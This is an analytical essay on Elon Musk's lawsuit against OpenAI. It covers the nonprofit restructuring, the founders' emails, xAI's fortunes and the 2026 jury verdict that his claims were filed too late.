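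Musk probably deserves little credit for the improvement, however. Delaware's attorney general had told the court in December 2024, before the bid, that she would examine whether any restructuring was fair and would act if it wasn't. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who campaigned over the restructuring, explains in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* (2025) that the two attorneys general rejected the December 2024 plan and forced major concessions. They could go to court to block the deal, while Musk's group could only make an offer that the board was free to refuse. The bid may have helped the attorneys general by giving them a number to cite, but Siegler doesn't mention it in his post on the final deal, *OpenAI Gets Their Cake and Microsoft Gets Their Stake*. He wrote there that the result was "not exactly the structure that OpenAI wanted", but one that the states and Microsoft would accept.

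His prediction of delay has even less support. Delay would have been expensive. According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, investors in OpenAI's last two funding rounds could reportedly reclaim up to $26.6 billion if it missed its deadlines for shedding nonprofit control. Siegler's September 2025 post *OpenAI & Microsoft Agree to Agree, Tentatively* mentioned Musk's "wrenches" but treated the impasse with Microsoft as the main obstacle. OpenAI finished restructuring about two months before the year-end deadline after which SoftBank, its largest new investor, could have withheld part of its money.

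Critics say the nonprofit did not get a fair price. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. He compared the deal to a mugging in which the mugger demands all your money and settles for half. His estimate depends on OpenAI earning enough to exceed the caps on investors' profits, a possibility Siegler found silly.

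The board seems to have been right to refuse Musk's money. Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit-law scholar, observed in the podcast interview *Emergency pod* that OpenAI had mentioned only stock as payment for the nonprofit, which made its offer riskier than cash. But at the end of 2025 the nonprofit's stake was worth about $167 billion on paper ($140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares), according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is about $70 billion more than Musk's group had offered, and the nonprofit still controlled the company.

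## Musk as a competitor, and the 2026 trial

At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyers again portrayed Musk as a rival, arguing that he did nothing until he saw OpenAI succeeding against xAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Some of the best evidence of his motives dates from long before xAI existed.

### The founders' emails

Many of the founders' emails became public before the trial. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) collected the exhibits, which go back to 2015.

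The early emails favor Musk. When Altman proposed a nonprofit in June 2015, Musk replied "Agree on all." That November he urged the founders to announce $1 billion in funding and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't. He gave far less, but he had no AI company of his own at the time.

The emails from 2017 and 2018 are much worse for Musk. By then the founders were discussing a for-profit company that could raise more money. Musk asked for four of its seven board seats and 51% of the shares, and cut off his funding after the others refused, according to *Musk v. Altman*, the newsletter summary of Ars Technica's coverage. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, sent him an email headed "Honest Thoughts", warning that the proposed structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI." Musk replied that the others should either do something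 on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit."

Musk can cite that reply as a clear statement that his money was for a nonprofit, but he wrote it during an argument over how much of a for-profit he would control. In early 2018 he also forwarded an email suggesting that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow" and called the idea "exactly right." Musk runs Tesla, which has public shareholders to satisfy, so joining it would have compromised OpenAI's independence at least as much as the later deal with Microsoft did.

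Musk said his reason was that only Tesla could hope to compete with Google. He may well have believed this, since he founded OpenAI partly because he feared Google. Still, the emails suggest that he objected less to a for-profit than to one he didn't control. They also weaken his complaint about secrecy, because he replied "Yup" in January 2016 when Sutskever told him that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

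OpenAI's side had an embarrassing document too, a journal Brockman had kept. Swift (2026), in *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*, judged in January that it was likely to be a major problem for the defense. In one entry Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" His stake in OpenAI was worth $30 billion by the time of the trial, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. The journal supports Musk's claim that the founders wanted to get rich, but it is not evidence of why he sued.

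### A pause letter and a new company

In February 2023 Altman texted Musk, "You're my hero," and told him his public attacks on OpenAI hurt. Musk apologized for the hurt but added that "the fate of civilization is at stake." Fortune (2026) reported the exchange from the pretrial documents.

The next month Musk signed an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A couple of weeks earlier he had registered a company in Nevada called X.AI, which he announced in July. A pause would have slowed OpenAI while his new company was hiring and buying chips. He could have been sincere about the letter and still started the company, if he expected other developers to ignore it and wanted a lab he trusted competing with them. That was roughly the reasoning behind OpenAI in 2015. But from March 2023 onward, almost anything that slowed OpenAI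 also helped Musk's business.

His testimony didn't make him look like a careful guardian of AI safety. According to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*, OpenAI's lawyer confronted him with having called members of its safety team "jackasses". Musk also admitted that he didn't know what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them. (AI companies publish such documents to describe a model's risks and how they tested it.)

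Musk's best answer to the charge that he was acting as a competitor was his request that any award go to OpenAI's nonprofit. His side estimated the award at up to $134 billion, from OpenAI and Microsoft together. He made the request only a few weeks before the trial, and giving up the money would cost a man of his wealth little. Taking that much from OpenAI's business would also have hurt his competitor no matter who received it. But a donor who cared only about the charity would have asked for the same thing.

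His other requests were harder to separate from his business interests. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, and he was trying to block the stock market listing OpenAI planned for late 2026. SpaceX, which owned xAI by then, was also preparing to go public.

Two days before the trial, Musk texted Brockman about settling. Brockman suggested Musk drop the claims against individuals, and Musk replied that by the end of the week Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America." The Next Web reported that the jury never saw this text because the judge ruled that settlement talks were inadmissible. Musk's reply reads more like a personal threat than an attempt to rescue a charity, though people do send angry messages during lawsuits.

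### How strong a competitor was xAI?

Siegler changed his mind about xAI as its results changed. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which outperformed its leading rivals on the tests published at the time. In *We're Seemingly Still in the "Throw Money At It" AI Era*, Siegler found this "remarkable" because xAI had started more or less from zero a couple of years before. He thought Musk's bet on Colossus, a huge data center in Memphis, might be paying off, and that any company with enough money and will could seemingly get back into the race.

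SpaceX bought xAI, which already owned X, in February 2026. Siegler joked in *Space Twitter!* that the social network "technically has a home in the stars." Later that month, he noted in Spyglass' *Mind the AI* that six of xAI's twelve co-founders had left. He attributed the departures to overwork and to the merger, which let them cash in their shares sooner.

In March Musk conceded that xAI was "not built right first time around" and said he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up." Siegler then took back much of his earlier view in a post whose title begins "Maybe You Can't Just Throw Money at AI". Marcus, in *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, went further and treated xAI's troubles as evidence against the whole idea of improving AI with more computing power. That doesn't follow, because OpenAI and Anthropic were also spending enormous sums on computing power,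 and their models kept getting better. Musk's explanation, that he had built the company badly, fits the facts better.

xAI's most important weakness was in coding, by then the most valuable market for AI. In April SpaceX bought an option to acquire Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, for $60 billion. If it didn't buy the company, it would owe Cursor $10 billion. In *Inklings #001*, Siegler wrote that the deal made sense because xAI was under "immense pressure" and couldn't yet compete in coding. A few days later he argued in *AI in the Sky* that Musk's businesses were best understood as one company.

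On 6 May, in the second week of the trial, Anthropic agreed to rent all the capacity of the original Colossus data center, which gave it more than 220,000 Nvidia chips that it badly needed. Siegler, in *Anthropic Boosts SpaceX into the Neocloud Orbit*, explained that SpaceX had chips to spare because xAI wasn't using as many as the combined company had hoped. Renting them out turned a weakness into a business that SpaceX could show to investors. Musk gave a more flattering explanation, saying that SpaceX had already moved its own training to a newer data center, Colossus 2, as Contrary Research's *SpaceX's Compounding Hardware Advantage* reported. Both explanations can be true, but a company short of computing power would probably have kept the old center as well.

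Siegler also saw a motive for the deal beyond business. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, as Musk had, and Siegler thought the two companies shared "a common enemy in Sam Altman." Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) gave the same explanation and noted that Musk had been calling Anthropic "evil" three months earlier.

The deal is fairly strong evidence that Musk was not guarding OpenAI's original mission. Anthropic is a for-profit company that keeps its best models closed, and he was accusing OpenAI of much the same thing in court that week. The deal gave him a second way to gain from OpenAI's troubles, since he now earned money from its strongest rival even if Grok never caught up.

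On the day of the deal, Musk announced that he was dissolving xAI as a separate company and making it part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI. In *Inklings #010*, Siegler quoted an investor who compared OpenAI to Coke, Anthropic to Pepsi and Grok to RC Cola, and asked what, if anything, could get Grok back into the race. The next day he wrote that the company sounded "more like exAI right now." By July, the research firm SemiAnalysis described the top of the field as a two-horse race between OpenAI and Anthropic. It put SpaceXAI's sales of computing power to Anthropic and Google at $26 billion a year. Musk was still competing with OpenAI, but he was having more success as a supplier to its rivals.

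### The federal suit before the jury

Musk's federal complaint grew to 26 claims. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to freeze OpenAI's conversion during the case because Musk had not shown that he was likely to win. But she took the charity question seriously enough to offer him an early trial on it.

Musk dropped his fraud claims a few days before the trial. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v. Altman et al*, that left two claims against OpenAI and its founders: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means wrongly keeping money they made from his donations.

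Musk accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. Dropping the fraud claims simplified his case because he no longer had to prove that Altman and Brockman had meant to deceive him.

The jury was only advisory. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) explained that judges traditionally decide claims of this type themselves, and that Gonzalez Rogers would make the final decision.

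In his opening statement, Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, said that a museum can run a gift shop, but the shop can't loot the museum and sell the Picassos. He asked jurors to keep three questions in mind, none of which concerned when Musk should have sued. The Ringer (2026) listed them as whether OpenAI had a charitable mission, whether Altman and Brockman violated it, and whether Microsoft knew.

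Musk's lawyers also made a mistake during his cross-examination. They failed to object to a document, which opened the door to evidence about the $97.4 billion bid that they had wanted to keep out. Atkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* that the judge paused the trial to question them about it.

Siegler thought it was "probably for the best" that AGI hardly came up, since lawyers would have had to explain a famously vague idea to jurors.

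### Discovery as a weapon

Axios' *Musk vs. Altman is about what we don't already know* (2026) argued on the second day of the trial that the verdict might matter less than what each side could reveal about the other, and that Altman had more to lose. He faced questions about former colleagues, including Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, who had accused him of being untruthful. Jurors also saw text messages from the days after the board fired him. In one, Murati described the situation as "directionally very bad", which became a joke among people following the trial. Siegler borrowed the phrase to sum up the affair, adding, "At least we'll always have the emails. And journal entries."

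It is reasonable to guess that Musk sued to get this material. The Ringer (2026) thought it "safe to say" that he wanted to force out embarrassing or proprietary information about a competitor, and OpenAI's lawyers had warned of the same thing in 2024. Ron Baron's reported remark about using the bid to see "behind the wall" at OpenAI also supports this guess. But no document has come out in which Musk gives discovery as his reason for suing.

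Siegler has discussed how a competitor could use discovery against OpenAI in a different case. In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, alleging that former Apple employees had taken trade secrets to OpenAI's hardware division. In *Reading Between the Apple v. OpenAI Lawsuit Lines*, Siegler (2026) suspected that Apple's real aim might be "unlocking a discovery process that unearths who-knows-what-else." Discovery would at least show what OpenAI was building. He also asked whether Altman could sit through more depositions and the release of more embarrassing emails and texts, and suggested that OpenAI might do better to settle.

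In the same post he pointed out that a company that sues has to hand over its own files too, which Apple has never liked. Musk had the same problem, and the jury learned through discovery that he had demanded 51% of the shares. In a separate lawsuit that xAI brought in Texas, OpenAI (2026) accused xAI of systematically destroying relevant documents and pointed to Musk's enthusiasm for messaging apps that delete messages automatically. The accusation comes from an opponent, but it shows that OpenAI was using discovery against Musk as well.

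The disclosures damaged OpenAI less than Axios expected. The company was valued at $852 billion after the verdict and was still on course for one of the largest stock market listings ever, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

### Why the verdict turned on a date

Bettors on the prediction market Kalshi gave Musk a 58% chance of winning when the trial opened and only about 20% after closing arguments, as Semafor reported. On 18 May the jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding the same day and dismissed the claims.

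A filing deadline usually runs from the point when a person knew, or should have known, that they had grounds to sue. KTVU gives the limits in this case as two to three years. The reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Musk filed the federal suit in August 2024.
2. Counting back, he was too late on a claim with a three-year limit if he had grounds to sue before August 2021. For a two-year limit, the cutoff was August 2022.
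3. Molo said that the turning point was January 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion, as The Next Web reported. If that was when Musk first had grounds to sue, he was in time under either limit.
4. OpenAI said that Musk had known about its plans for years. It had created the for-profit arm in 2019, and in September 2020, after Microsoft got its exclusive licence, Musk himself tweeted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft."
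5. The jury agreed with OpenAI about the timing, so it had no reason to decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had broken one.

A court would have to dismiss even a valid claim if it came too late, so OpenAI can't fairly cite the verdict as proof that it kept to its mission. Musk can't fairly treat it as a technicality either, since deadlines exist partly because memories fade, and much of this case depended on what people had said to each other in 2015 and 2017.

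The deadline also meant that evidence of OpenAI openly moving away from its nonprofit roots in 2019 and 2020 could hurt Musk's case. The more open the move was, the easier it was to show a broken promise, but the harder it was to explain why he had waited until 2024 to sue. The jury's finding weakens his account of the timing but doesn't establish his motive.

Siegler had expected a short deliberation. He joked about whether Californians could sue over the wasted tax money. Musk's legal team had already announced an appeal, and Siegler suggested that Musk find a new lawyer for it.

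Musk's appeal looks difficult. The decision is up to a higher court, the Ninth Circuit, although the headline of Platformer's *Following* said that the trial judge, Gonzalez Rogers, had vowed to throw the appeal out too. Appeals judges rarely overturn a finding about what someone knew and when, so Musk has a better chance of winning by showing that she made a legal mistake, for example in how she explained the deadline to the jury. Even if he succeeded, the most likely result would be another trial, where he would still have to prove that his donations came with binding conditions.
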